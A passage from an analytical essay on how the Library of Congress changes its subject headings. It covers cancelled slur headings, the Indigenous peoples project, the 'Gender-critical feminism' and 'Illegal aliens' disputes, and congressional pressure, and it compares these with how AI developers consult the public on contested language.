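Until the second half of the twentieth century, only the Library's own cataloguers could propose headings. Outsiders could not read the full rules until 1984, when the Library began publishing its manual.

In his 1971 book, *Prejudices and Antipathies*, Berman went through headings about people and suggested remedies. In one example, the catalogue linked "Rogues and vagabonds" to "Gipsies". He wanted the link deleted, and by 2003 it was gone and "Gipsies" had become "Romanies". Some reviewers praised the book, but another, Seymour Lubetzky, called Berman "emotional, bitter and misplaced" for seeing political significance in a technical question. Many librarians also resisted changes because revising a heading in their card catalogues took a lot of work.

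After the book appeared, the heading "Negroes" lasted four more years, "Race question" about eleven, "Jewish question" thirteen, "Catholics as scientists" sixteen, and "Mixed bloods", used for Indigenous people of mixed descent, twenty. Knowlton could date only some of the changes, so his study does not give an average. He reports that changes became easier and more frequent after a computerised catalogue arrived in 1986.

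By July 2003, the Library had not made 80 of the 225 changes Berman suggested (36 percent). Some of these cases show a lasting bias, such as the many religious headings that still referred to Christianity without saying so. In others, the Library solved the same problem differently. Berman wanted more subdivisions under "Woman" to match those under "Man", the Library's heading for humanity in general, but the Library switched to "Human beings" instead. The adoption rate therefore understates how far the Library addressed his complaints. It may also overstate his influence, because other librarians were pressing for some of the same changes.

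In 1995 the Library set up the Subject Authority Cooperative Program (SACO), through which cataloguers elsewhere can propose new headings and changes to existing ones. To do so they have to learn a complicated system. Ferris counts more than a thousand instruction sheets in the manual, and cites two teachers of cataloguing, Taylor and Joudrey, who spend three to four weeks of an advanced course on LCSH and find it the hardest part for students. Ferris considers the procedure adequate for keeping the vocabulary inclusive, and credits the Library's workshops with getting her started. A reader who objects to a heading, however, will usually need a professional cataloguer to turn the objection into a proposal.

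### The cancelled headings for slurs

On June 18, 2024, the Library of Congress posted a notice titled "Cancellation of LCSH Headings for Slurs". These headings were for works about a word itself, such as studies of its origins. The Library of Congress list for July 2024 contains five of them: "Gook (The English word)" and the equivalent headings for "Homo", "Shyster", "Slut" and "Spade". Works on these words now go under "English language--Slurs", along with general works on slurs. The Library established that heading in November 2024, according to lvciszh's *English language--Slurs*, which displays the record.

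In each cancelled record, the Library explains that the general heading covers the topic. That explains why it merged the headings, but not why it also dropped the usual cross-references. In a note on the new record, the Library lists the five old headings and states that references from them "will not be made". Presumably it did not want catalogues to display the words. Such a policy fits the prohibitionist view that a slur offends even when somebody only mentions it.

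Suppose a student wants a book about the history of "shyster". A subject search for the word used to lead to the heading, but now finds neither a heading nor a cross-reference to the right one. The student can still search titles for the word, or look through everything under "English language--Slurs". But many people know "shyster" simply as an insult for a dishonest lawyer, and may not think to look under slurs.

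Few readers are likely to run into this problem. Wayne State, for example, had only one of the five headings in its catalogue. But leaving out the cross-references also does little good, because the people most likely to see one have just typed the word themselves. Readers browsing an alphabetical list might also come across one, which is a better reason to hide them. A catalogue could address this by showing cross-references only in response to a search.

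The July list keeps some other discarded names as cross-references. Its entry for a highway in southern Chile removes the dictator Augusto Pinochet's name from the heading but retains both the old heading and the nickname "Pinochet's Folly" as references.

The Library added a sheet called "Offensive Words" to its manual on December 9, 2024, almost six months after it announced the cancellations. Before then, cataloguers could not have judged the decision against a published rule on offensive words.

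### Replacing "Indians"

In September 2025 the Library of Congress replaced the heading "Indians" with "Indigenous peoples" and "Indigenous peoples--America". This time it kept the old heading as a cross-reference, together with "American Indians" and "Amerindians".

The cancellation was part of a project the Library began in spring 2024. *Project Overview*, the Library of Congress's account of the project, lists nine consultants. All are librarians or information professionals from Indigenous peoples, including members of the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, the Blackfeet Nation and the Tsimshian Nation. They meet monthly to decide which headings to review first, and they research names and contact communities to gather evidence for the changes.

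When a heading names a particular people, the Library of Congress's interim rules require evidence of the name those people prefer. The Library requires the strongest evidence of consultation for groups in the United States. It is more flexible outside North America, where language differences can make direct contact difficult and governments recognise groups in different ways. Members of US tribes can write directly to the policy division to update the heading for their own community.

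In its first phase, the project changed or cancelled 179 headings, including "Indians" and some of its narrower headings. The second phase, under way in 2026, is meant to replace "Indians of North America" and the matching headings for Mexico, Central America, South America and the West Indies. It also covers the names of individual peoples in places such as Alaska, Arizona and Oklahoma. The Library held a public online meeting about the project on May 13, 2026.

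The Library expects to deal with thousands of headings. The cataloguing team has five members, two from the Library and three from other institutions. The first phase took about a year and a half, and at that rate even 2,000 headings would take almost 17 years. The work should speed up, since the first phase included recruiting the consultants and agreeing on the main replacement term. But many of the remaining headings name particular peoples, and somebody has to find out what each one wants to be called.

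## Who is consulted, and how much their views count

When a heading names an Indigenous people, the Library of Congress looks for evidence of what that people wants to be called. For most other headings, it posts a list of proposals and accepts comments by email. Both are consultation, a word that covers at least four different rights: to comment before a decision, to put a proposal on the agenda, to get a reasoned reply to one's arguments from whoever decides, and to vote on the decision.

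The Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH) offer these rights to different people:

| Right | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anyone, usually by email before a deadline | The Library need not answer |
| Propose | Cataloguers at partner libraries, and others by web form or email | A proposal needs research and a set format |
| Reasoned reply | People whose proposals the Library turns down | Commenters get no individual answer, and accepted proposals come without reasons |
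| Vote | Nobody outside the Library | Staff keep the final say |

The right to comment is the most widely held, but it takes some skill to use. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 11 LCSH* (2024) included a proposed heading for redlining, the practice of withholding financial services from neighbourhoods with many minority residents. It was listed among unrelated headings, such as those for beer kegs and space elevators. At the time, "Redlining" was only a cross-reference to two headings, for discrimination in credit cards and in mortgage loans. A reader who wanted a heading for the whole practice had to find the entry, understand its codes and write by November 12. The Library rejected the proposal. According to Bailund and colleagues, it acknowledged that redlining had occurred in many financial contexts but preferred the existing, more specific headings.

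### Funnels

Cataloguers who want to propose headings can join a "funnel", a group that prepares proposals together, often on one subject, such as African American topics, gender and sexuality, or medicine. Michael (2025), in *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action*, explains that funnels bring experienced cataloguers together with subject experts, students and early-career librarians. Members can also work anonymously, which protects people who might face retaliation for proposing a controversial heading.

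Funnels have changed some prominent headings. The African American funnel added "Historically Black colleges and universities" in 2022 and helped change "Slaves" to "Enslaved persons" in 2023. That year the gender and sexuality funnel got "Gays" changed to "Gay people" and proposed "Gender-affirming care". In 2024 the medical funnel replaced "Hearing impaired" with "Hard of hearing people".

Even a well-documented proposal can fail, as the African American funnel's proposal for "White flight" did. The Library gave a reason for rejecting it but did not respond when librarians disputed that reason on a public mailing list. The funnel had no right to a reply.

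A funnel makes the right to propose headings much more useful to librarians, but it helps readers much less. Its members choose to join, and nobody elects them to speak for the people their headings describe. Some members may belong to the groups described, and others may know the literature well, but neither makes them representative.

### The proposal for "Gender-critical feminism"

"Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" is the LCSH heading for a feminist movement whose supporters do not accept trans women as women and want to exclude them from some women's spaces and organisations. Many supporters call themselves "gender-critical". Their opponents often call them "TERFs", short for "trans-exclusionary radical feminists".

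In late November 2024 the Library posted a proposal to change the heading to "Gender-critical feminism". Its justification included the claim that the existing term was a slur. The gender and sexuality funnel responded with a ten-page statement, and a group of public and academic librarians wrote an open letter. Both argued that the proposal did not meet the Library's requirements.

The funnel disputed the proposal's figures on how often people use each name. It cited a Merriam-Webster entry, the term's frequency in Google Books and its number of Google search results as evidence that the existing term was established. It also said that members of the movement had used the term themselves and that the term described their position more clearly. Finally, it found a technical mistake in the proposal, which listed the old name as a broader topic instead of a cross-reference.

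The funnel argued that an oppressive group was calling the term a slur to present itself as the victim and avoid blame for harm to trans people. This argument mainly concerns the motives of people who make the claim. Even if it is right about them, the term could still be insulting.

People who favour "gender-critical" have a reasonable case, because it is the name they chose and it appears in published work. *Have Efforts to Suppress Gender-Critical Books and Speakers Done "Irreversible Damage" to Librarianship?*, an article in a librarians' newsletter, lists several books from the movement, including Holly Lawford-Smith's *Gender-critical Feminism* (2022). It complains that few libraries hold them, counting 113 libraries in WorldCat with Lawford-Smith's book and 282 with Kathleen Stock's *Material Girls*. If libraries buy few of a movement's books, their catalogues will contain less evidence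 of the words it uses. Counts from Google Books have a related weakness, because a term can be common there mainly because a movement's critics use it.

Supporters of these views also say that hostile labels keep them out of debate. When Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, invited comments on two videos about trans people, one American wrote that people should be able to discuss access to women's spaces "without being branded as bigots" (Oversight Board, *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, 2024). The comment was about social media rules, not library headings, but the complaint is similar. People have objected to the acronym in universities too. *TERF wars* (Pearce, Erikainen and Vincent, 2020) describes an exam invigilator in Britain who raised a concern because students had used "TERF" in their answers to criticise a range of positions.

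The Library's rules gave the claim some support. While the proposal was still open for comment, the Library added a sheet on offensive words to its manual. The sheet covers derogatory terms for people's race, religion or sexuality, and for their "social views" and "political views". Under that definition, a term for a political movement can be offensive even if it does not fit a philosopher's definition of a slur. Bailund and colleagues want the Library to remove social and political views from the definition because they think political groups will use those categories to silence criticism.

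The case against the change is stronger, partly because the heading spells the name out in full. People do use "TERF" as abuse, but "trans-exclusionary radical feminism" describes what the movement wants to do, and a reader who has never heard of the movement can understand it. "Gender-critical" is harder to interpret, since many feminists who support trans rights also criticise gender roles. The existing heading's weak point is "radical", because radical feminism is a particular school of thought and not everyone with gender-critical views belongs to it. That would be a reason to consider a separate heading for the wider movement, or at least a cross-reference from its own name.

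### The meeting and the official reason

The comment period closed on December 17, according to the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 4* (2024). More than 300 people had commented by then. The decision was due at an editorial meeting on January 17, 2025.

The Library opened registration for the online meeting on January 13. All 75 places were taken within hours, and the Library announced the next day that the meeting was full. Librarians complained on a mailing list that people in some time zones had little chance to register. One pointed out that the cooperative cataloguing program had 290 full member institutions, so only about a quarter could send even one person. On January 15 the Library lifted the limit. More than 100 people attended. The proposal was the first item on the agenda, and the Library rejected it.

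Michael says nearly 400 responses had arrived by then. In its published explanation, the Library said it had received "over 300 email comments demanding rejection of this proposal". Bailund and colleagues quote this statement and describe it as the Library's rationale. It does not settle whether the term is a slur, which name is more common or whether the mistake in the format mattered.

### What the emails proved

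The emails were good evidence that many librarians opposed the change strongly enough to write, but much weaker evidence of what anyone else thought. Supporters shared links to the open letter and the funnel's statement on professional mailing lists, Slack and Discord. Some people from outside the profession wrote too, but a campaign run through these channels would mostly reach librarians and archivists. It would reach few gender-critical feminists, and only those trans people who worked in libraries or knew somebody who did.

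The responses were also not independent. If 300 people object by repeating the Google Books figures they read in the same statement, the Library still has only one set of figures. It could have learned more about usage from a single email with a better source.

Librarians' views deserve some weight, because librarians use the headings every day and have to explain them to readers. But the Library could have cited the arguments in the emails instead of the number of emails. Citing the number suggested that a larger campaign could get a different result. Supporters of "Gender-critical feminism" now have a reason to organise one, and they could probably find 400 people to send emails.

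Objections from many librarians have not always changed the Library's decisions. When librarians objected to replacing the Gulf of Mexico's name, the Library acknowledged their comments but said that it defers to a federal naming board, according to a library consortium (CCS, 2025). The campaign against "Gender-critical feminism" succeeded, but the Library rejected a heading that the funnel had proposed on the same list, "Sexual minority high school students", which was one of several new headings for LGBTQ+ topics. The Library said that "at this time" it did not want headings that described this age group by sexual orientation or gender identity. It suggested that libraries use another vocabulary, such as Homosaurus, which specialises in LGBTQ+ terms.

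The Library sometimes offers little consultation, as a less political dispute shows. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop adding form subdivisions to new records from February. These are the endings that tell readers what kind of work a book is, such as "Fiction" in "African Americans--Fiction". Library organisations had sent the Library questions about the plan the previous September, but it answered many of them only when it announced the decision, so nobody could use those answers to argue against the plan beforehand.

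An American Library Association working group that wanted to keep the subdivisions received 699 responses to its survey of library workers, according to its January report (2026). That is more than the number of emails about gender-critical feminism, although a survey response is not necessarily an objection. The Library went ahead. It had assured other libraries that they could keep using the subdivisions, but within weeks Tomaras (2026), in *Deletions of authority records with $v in the CYAC (children's subjects) vocabulary*, reported that it was proposing to delete such records from its vocabulary for children's books and asked librarians to email their objections. The Library approved the deletions in April, according to the working group's *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress* (2026).

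The amount of work involved may explain part of the difference. Rejecting "Gender-critical feminism" left the catalogue as it was, while keeping form subdivisions would have meant continuing work that the Library wanted to stop. Comments are likely to have the most influence when accepting them requires little work from the institution.

### Fewer meetings

The struggle over places at the January meeting followed an earlier dispute. Until June 2024 the policy division held open monthly editorial meetings where outside librarians could help discuss individual proposals. On June 3 it announced that the meetings would become quarterly and might cover other topics (Library of Congress' *Upcoming Changes to LCSH Subject Editorial Meetings*, 2024). It wanted time for larger questions, such as projects to improve terms, changes to its documentation and the move to linked data, a format that lets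 computers connect catalogue records with other information.

Funnel coordinators drafted the *Open letter to the Library of Congress about the Editorial Meeting changes*, which gained more than 100 signatures on its first day and 211 in total. The signatories said the monthly meetings had taught many librarians how the procedure worked and let them influence individual proposals. They expected librarians to have less say if meetings became less frequent and covered broader subjects. They asked the Library to pause the change and discuss it with cataloguers first, and suggested it could also hold open office hours.

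The Library did not pause, and held the first quarterly meeting on September 20, limited to 100 people. It later began holding office hours, which are for asking questions, not for deciding on headings. It also posts notes and presentations from the quarterly meetings online (Library of Congress' *Meeting News, Events, Reports*).

The Library had a fair point that a monthly meeting that goes through hundreds of proposals leaves little time to discuss why the same problems recur. But with fewer meetings, the division probably settles more proposals in private. In 2025 even the quarterly meetings and office hours paused while the Library moved to a new computer system (*Save the date*, 2025).

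Bailund and colleagues want the monthly meetings back. They also recommend an outside advisory group for LCSH, like those the Library already has for its terms for demographic groups and genres, with more power to make decisions. An American Library Association working group proposed in 2023 that such bodies include members of the groups that the headings describe and exclude representatives of organisations whose experts harm marginalised people.

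That exclusion would make the group's meetings calmer, but it would settle some disputes in advance. Many trans people would say that gender-critical organisations harm them, and many gender-critical feminists would deny it. Whoever chose the members would have to decide who was right before the group discussed any headings. It would be fairer to let both sides submit evidence and to keep the decision with people who must explain it in writing.

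The Library plans to start a discussion group on modernising LCSH in January 2027. In June 2026 librarians were collecting signatures for a letter asking who would be in the group and what it would cover.

### How AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have mostly used surveys to consult people about contested behaviour. A survey can reach people who would never read a list of proposals, but the developer chooses the participants and the questions.

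In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution" and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The experimental model showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well at language and maths. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

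Polis groups participants by how they vote, and the organisers looked for statements that every group supported. This is a sensible way to find principles that most people can accept, but it removes the contested ones. If one group wanted a chatbot to say "undocumented immigrant" and another wanted "illegal immigrant", neither statement would pass, and the developer would still have to choose a term.

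OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked more directly about difficult cases. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which values differ, and gave reasons for their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied and reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. It also published the data for other researchers to analyse.

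Unlike people who comment on headings, these participants could react to examples without first learning a technical format. But they could not add subjects to the agenda, and OpenAI decided which disagreements called for a change. A thousand people spread over several countries are also too few to show what most small groups think. If trans people made up 1 percent of the sample, it would include only about ten of them.

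Meta's Oversight Board invites public comments and publishes a written decision. In the case about the two videos, people had two weeks in 2024 to comment, and the Board published their comments, including one from a representative of the Independent Women's Forum, an American advocacy group (Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*). In April 2025 the Board explained why the videos could stay up and recommended that Meta remove "transgenderism", a word that many trans people find insulting, from its hateful conduct policy. The Board's policy recommendations do not bind Meta. Anyone can compare the comments with the Board's reasons, whereas the Library's explanation for keeping "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" gives only the number of emails.

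### Why the choice of raters matters

Developers also consult people when they pay raters to label offensive text. The raters rarely vote on a policy, but classifiers learn from their labels, so their opinions can have more effect than a public survey.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared Americans' ratings of toxic language with their politics and beliefs. People who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their ratings would therefore tend to miss abuse of Black people and flag more of what Black people write.

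A developer can hide differences of opinion between groups by taking a majority vote. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members find a post about them offensive, but only 20 percent of other people do. If the group makes up a tenth of the raters, 24 percent of all raters will find the post offensive, so the majority label will be "harmless". If only members of the group rate it, the label will be "offensive".

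*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make the choice of whose views count visible. A model predicts how individual raters would judge a text, and the developer specifies the mix of people whose predicted judgments are used. When people who moderate online content chose their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

Choosing raters by identity has limits too, because members of a group disagree, as Chance and colleagues found with slurs. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained language models to predict individual raters' labels on five tasks from facts such as age and gender. The models improved, but mostly because they learned the habits of particular raters, and they learned little about how demographic traits relate to judgments. If a developer hires one Black rater or one trans rater, that person's opinion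 may therefore be a poor guide to what others in the group think.

Even a large and varied pool of people would not settle whose reaction should count. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should say "trans-exclusionary radical feminist" could ask gender-critical feminists, whom the term describes, or trans people, whom the movement wants to exclude. The two groups would probably give opposite answers, so a pool with equal numbers of each would be evenly split.

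## When a legislature intervenes in a heading

Members of the US Congress decide the Library of Congress's budget, which gives them leverage over the Library that most people who comment on its headings lack. In 2016 some of them used that leverage to defend the heading "Illegal aliens", and the dispute lasted until the Library replaced the heading in 2021.

### The heading and the students' request

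The first edition of LCSH included the heading "Aliens" for people who are not citizens of the country they live in. In 1980 the Library added "Aliens, Illegal" for books about people who live in a country unlawfully, and in 1993 it changed the wording to "Illegal aliens". The Library said it took the phrase from the books and reference works it consulted, in an account that Taylor (2016) reprints in *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"*.

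Melissa Padilla, a student at Dartmouth College, kept coming across the phrase "illegal aliens" in her research. She told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that a university "should be free of the racist phrases I heard growing up". In 2014 she and other members of a student group for immigrants' rights worked with a Dartmouth librarian, John DeSantis, to submit five proposals asking the Library of Congress to use "Undocumented immigrants" instead.

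The Library refused that December. It called "Illegal aliens" an "inherently legal heading" and preferred the term that legal sources such as *Black's Law Dictionary* used. It also argued that "undocumented immigrants" means something different. A tourist who overstays a visa has a passport and may have no plan to settle, so "undocumented" and "immigrant" can both be wrong.

### The decision of March 2016

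In January 2016 the governing council of the American Library Association also asked for "Undocumented immigrants". The Library of Congress still disliked the term, but on February 19 its staff, including legal cataloguers and members of the Law Library and the Congressional Research Service, met and chose different words.

"Aliens" would become "Noncitizens", partly because people took the word to mean beings from other planets. George, Grant and colleagues (2021) report in *A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes* that some libraries found the heading on books about extraterrestrials. "Illegal aliens" would give way to two headings used together, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", so the catalogue would describe an act as unauthorized rather than a person as illegal. The Library's main reason was that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative, and it pointed out that the Associated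 Press no longer called people illegal. The old phrase would stay as a cross-reference.

Rojas reports in *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* that about 6,900 catalogue records needed revision. When the Library announced the change on March 22, it wrote that the heading "will therefore be cancelled" and that the revisions would appear on a tentative list no earlier than May, so the public could comment only after the Library had announced the result.

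### What Congress did

On April 13 Diane Black, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to make the Library keep "Aliens", "Illegal aliens" and related headings as they had been in 2015. ProPublica's *Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act* (2016) lists 35 cosponsors, all Republicans. The bill went to a committee, which took no action.

Mike Turner, a Republican from Ohio, had more success when he asked for wording on the headings to accompany the annual spending bill for Congress and its agencies. In its report on the bill, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2017* (2016), the House Appropriations Committee told the Library, "to the extent practicable", to "maintain certain subject headings that reflect terminology used in title 8", the part of the US Code that covers immigration. Democrats on the committee tried to remove the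 sentence and lost 25 to 24, even with four Republican votes. The House passed the bill on June 10.

The University of Illinois Library and others overstate what happened when they write that the House "ordered" the Library of Congress to keep using the terms. The sentence was in the committee's report, which explains a bill but is not part of it, so it would not have become law even if the bill had. It named no heading, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" left the Library of Congress some discretion.

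Still, it was more than advice, because the committee helps set the Library's budget. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* (2016), a column for academic librarians, concluded that the disputed headings would stay unless the Library chose "to ignore the express wishes of its funders".

The Senate never passed the House bill. Temporary measures funded the Library until May 5, 2017, when a combined spending law took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2017). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* (2017) contains the part of the law's explanatory statement that covers the Library. Agencies were still to comply with the earlier committee reports unless the statement provided otherwise. For subject headings, the statement directed the Library, "in lieu of" the earlier wording, to publish its process for adding and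 changing headings. It said the process should be transparent, allow input from interested parties, including people in Congress, and "consider" sources such as statutes, legal reference works, websites and the titles of books in the collection.

| Document | What it asked of the Library | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's bill, April 2016 | Keep the headings as they were in 2015 | Binding if enacted | Never left committee |
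| House committee report, May 2016 | Where practicable, keep certain headings that reflect title 8 | Not law, but came from a committee that funds the Library | Replaced in 2017 |
| Explanatory statement, May 2017 | Publish a process, accept input and consider several kinds of source | Not law, but Congress expected the Library to comply | The Library published its process |

Congress as a whole never told the Library to keep "Illegal aliens". One committee came close, but Congress later replaced the committee's instruction with one that let the Library choose the wording.

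### Why the Library waited

On May 20, 2016, three days after the committee vote, the Library posted the changes on a tentative list and opened an online survey. *Library of Congress Releases Page For the Public to Comment* (Price, 2016) reproduces the terms, under which anyone could comment until July 20 and the Library would announce its decision "later this year". The Library announced no decision in 2016 or in the four years that followed.

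After May 2017, no instruction from Congress prevented the Library of Congress from changing the heading "Illegal aliens". The Library carried out Congress's new instruction, and its published description of the process lists lawmakers among the people whose comments it accepts. But when library associations asked about the heading in June 2019, the Library would not give a date for changing it.

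George and colleagues found no formal public statement from the Library about the heading after 2016, so its reasons have to be inferred. Baron and Gross, in *Sorrow, Fury, Helplessness, and Cynicism*, attribute the inaction to the backlash from conservative politicians and media, which is plausible because the Library needs money from Congress every year. But Tom Graves, the Georgia Republican who managed the spending bill, said that his committee had drafted its sentence in consultation with the Library. He also said, according to MPR News' *GOP ekes out win on Library of Congress' immigration terms* (2016), that the Library had privately admitted overstepping. If so, the Library had doubts of its own, though it still put the change out for comment.

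By 2020, dozens of libraries had changed or supplemented the term in their own catalogues, but a cataloguer interviewed for American Libraries' *Conscientious Cataloging* (2020) did not expect the Library of Congress to follow them.

The Library acted once the politics had changed. By April 2021 Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and that month the Biden administration told immigration agencies to stop using "illegal alien". In August the policy division reported that "the time has come" to make the change, and the Library announced it on November 12. The timing suggests that the Library waited until the change was less risky, but the evidence about the term had also changed. *Black's Law Dictionary*, which the Library had cited against the students in 2014, now included a note that people often viewed "illegal alien" as a "snarl-phrase".

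### Complaints from both sides

Cataloguers use two new headings, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", together for books that used to go under "Illegal aliens". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision for replacing "outdated and dehumanizing" terms.

Five days after the announcement, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun wrote to the Librarian of Congress, calling the change a "politically-motivated and Orwellian attempt to manipulate and control language" (Cruz, 2021). Congress had asked the Library to consider statutes and legal reference works, and the senators objected that the policy division said it had done so but listed none that supported the new headings. They also quoted the division's admission that the usage data did "not provide a clear picture of a significant trend".

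If the senators describe the report accurately, their criticism is fair, because outsiders cannot check a bare statement that somebody considered the statutes. But Congress had asked the Library to consider legal usage, which is a weaker duty than following it. The dictionary entry was also a legal reference source, even if the senators regarded the comment in it as mere opinion.

Some librarians and organizations felt the Library's decision did not go far enough, according to SWAN, a library consortium that had replaced the old terms in its own catalogue earlier in 2021. They could object that the catalogue still labels these books "illegal", and that the Library had proposed the milder "Unauthorized immigration" five years before.

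The word fits some cases better than others. Crossing the US border without inspection is a crime, while overstaying a visa is generally grounds for deportation but not a crime. "Unauthorized" covers both without suggesting a crime. The new heading also has a fault the Library had found in "Undocumented immigrants", because a tourist who overstays isn't necessarily an immigrant.

The Library's choice of "Illegal immigration" has the advantage of applying the adjective to an act instead of to people, which addresses the most personal part of the insult. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida, the senior Democrat on the spending subcommittee, had made this distinction in 2016, when she told the House that acts can be illegal but "people are not illegal". The phrase is also familiar, so readers are likely to search for it, and it keeps a word that many opponents of the change would recognise.

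### Should Congress decide?

On June 9, 2016, Graves and Wasserman Schultz debated for most of an hour whether Congress should intervene in a Library of Congress heading, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* (2016). The case for intervention starts from the claim that the Library serves Congress. "We are Congress, and they are the Library of Congress," Graves told the House. Congress founded the Library in 1800, and the 2016 bill would have given it $629 million. On this view, a legislature may tell its own library how to label books, just as an employer may tell staff how to label files.

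Ownership gives Congress the power to intervene, but most people who use these headings are not in Congress, and many are not in the United States. A Canadian library that buys a book about migrants in Italy would normally use the same heading, even though title 8 has no bearing on the subject. The comparison with an employer's files becomes weaker as other libraries rely more widely on a vocabulary.

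It has also become less clear whom the Library answers to. President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in 2025, and House Democrats asked for an investigation into whether the White House had intruded on the legislative branch (Talking Points Memo's *Dems Call For IG Investigation Into Trump's Reckless Library Of Congress Upheaval* covers their letter). If the Library must use the words chosen by whoever controls it, a president might claim the same right to choose them as a committee.

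The next premise is that the law already uses the term. Graves insisted that his committee only wanted headings to be "consistent with U.S. Code". Cruz and Braun add that statutes have used "alien" since 1790, and that Supreme Court justices appointed by presidents of both parties have written "illegal alien". Legal terms can also be more exact. US law defines an alien as a person who is neither a citizen nor a national. Most people born in American Samoa are nationals but not citizens, so the heading "Noncitizens" could include them even though they are not legally aliens.

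This is a strong argument for "Aliens" and a weaker one for "Illegal aliens". According to Cato Institute figures that the senators cite, the main immigration statute contains "illegal alien" 33 times, "unauthorized alien" 21 times and "undocumented alien" 18 times. The two alternatives together appear more often than the phrase the senators defend. Graves conceded that title 8 has no single term. The Library could therefore have chosen "Unauthorized aliens" and still complied with his committee's sentence.

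Legal usage is also only one of the grounds for a heading. The Library gave it most weight in 2014, when it refused the students' request, and less in 2016, when it decided that the phrase had become an insult. In 2017, Congress itself listed statutes alongside websites and book titles. A word can remain in a statute long after it has stopped being polite. Wasserman Schultz pointed out that Congress had removed the last uses of "Negro" and "Oriental" from the US Code only weeks before the debate.

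Turner offered another defence of the old headings when he accused the Library of "censoring" them (Office of Congressman Turner, *TURNER Anti-Censorship Provision Passes House*, 2016). But a reader who typed "Illegal aliens" would still have found the books through the cross-reference. Cruz and Braun wanted the old heading on display and the new words as cross-references. A search for either term leads to the same books under both arrangements, so the dispute was over which term the Library should display as its own.

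The remaining premise, that members of Congress answer to voters and cataloguers do not, is therefore the most important. If the choice of word is a political judgment, it seems undemocratic to leave it to unelected staff. The Library's conduct in early 2016 gives this argument some force, since officials had chosen the new words at a private meeting before the public could comment.

But elections are a poor check on this heading. The people it describes are by definition not citizens, so they cannot vote in federal elections. Members of Congress therefore have much more reason to care what voters want to call these people than what the people themselves want to be called. A heading that followed election results could also change every few years, and libraries around the world would have to revise their records each time. Cataloguers are not accountable to noncitizens either, but their rules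 at least require evidence for a name.

The way Congress intervened also weakened its claim to democratic control. The sentence on headings was part of a $3.48 billion spending bill that also funded police and building repairs, among other things. A member who disliked the sentence could vote against it on the House floor only by voting against the whole bill. House leaders did not allow a vote on Wasserman Schultz's amendment to remove it, so the closest thing to a decision on the word was a 25 to 24 committee vote. Most voters could not have found out where their own representative stood.

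Wasserman Schultz told her opponents that they "should have just put that term right in the bill". Black's bill did name the headings, but the House never held a vote on it, which would have put every member on record.

### Overseeing a procedure and dictating a result

An elected body oversees a procedure when it sets rules for how an institution makes decisions, such as what it must publish, whom it must hear and what evidence it must weigh. It dictates a result when it tells the institution which word to use. Black's bill would have dictated a result. The 2017 statement oversaw the procedure, because cataloguers could follow it and still choose either "Illegal aliens" or "Noncitizens".

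The House committee's sentence reads like a general rule about sources, but the committee wrote it in response to one decision, and Turner presented it as a way to save two headings. Graves defended it as a real rule and welcomed the idea that members who disliked the terms should change title 8. A useful test of a rule is whether its supporters would still want it if it produced a word they disliked. Graves implied that he would, but the committee applied the rule only to immigration and left thousands of other headings alone.

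Cruz and Braun make both kinds of demand in their letter. They ask which statutes the policy division consulted, which is oversight of its procedure, and cataloguers who favour the new headings should want an answer too. They also try to settle the result by calling it "entirely unacceptable" to put the new phrases above the old ones.

The distinction matters in practice because overseeing a procedure can fix its faults without letting whichever party is in power choose the word. The 2017 statement dealt with a real weakness, and both sides can use the process that the Library published in response. For AI, a legislature would be overseeing a procedure if it required developers to publish their sensitivity lists and explain changes to them, but dictating a result if it required or forbade chatbots to say "illegal alien".

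However, procedural rules are not neutral. George and colleagues summarise a 2019 article on legal research in which Lo interprets the 2017 wording as favouring current legal terminology. The statement does list statutes and legal reference works ahead of the other sources. A legislature that cannot choose the word can still influence the choice by deciding what evidence counts, and for this heading a rule that gave priority to statutes would have largely determined it.

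Politicians can also influence a result without dictating it. The Library left its decision pending for four and a half years after Congress dropped the House committee's instruction. The delay protected the heading about as well as a formal order would have. Congress could have reduced this influence by requiring the Library to decide on each proposal by a fixed date and publish its reasons. The Library would then have had to defend "Illegal aliens" or replace it in 2017, and either side could have challenged its explanation.

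## When a rule hands the choice to another body

For most headings, anyone who wants a different word has to persuade the Library of Congress or, as in 2016, put pressure on it. But for place names, cataloguers normally use the name that the US Board on Geographic Names, a federal body, has approved. This is a deference rule, a standing rule that one body adopts whatever name another has chosen. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump ordered changes to names in the Board's databases, and the library headings soon changed too.

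### Why the Library follows the Board

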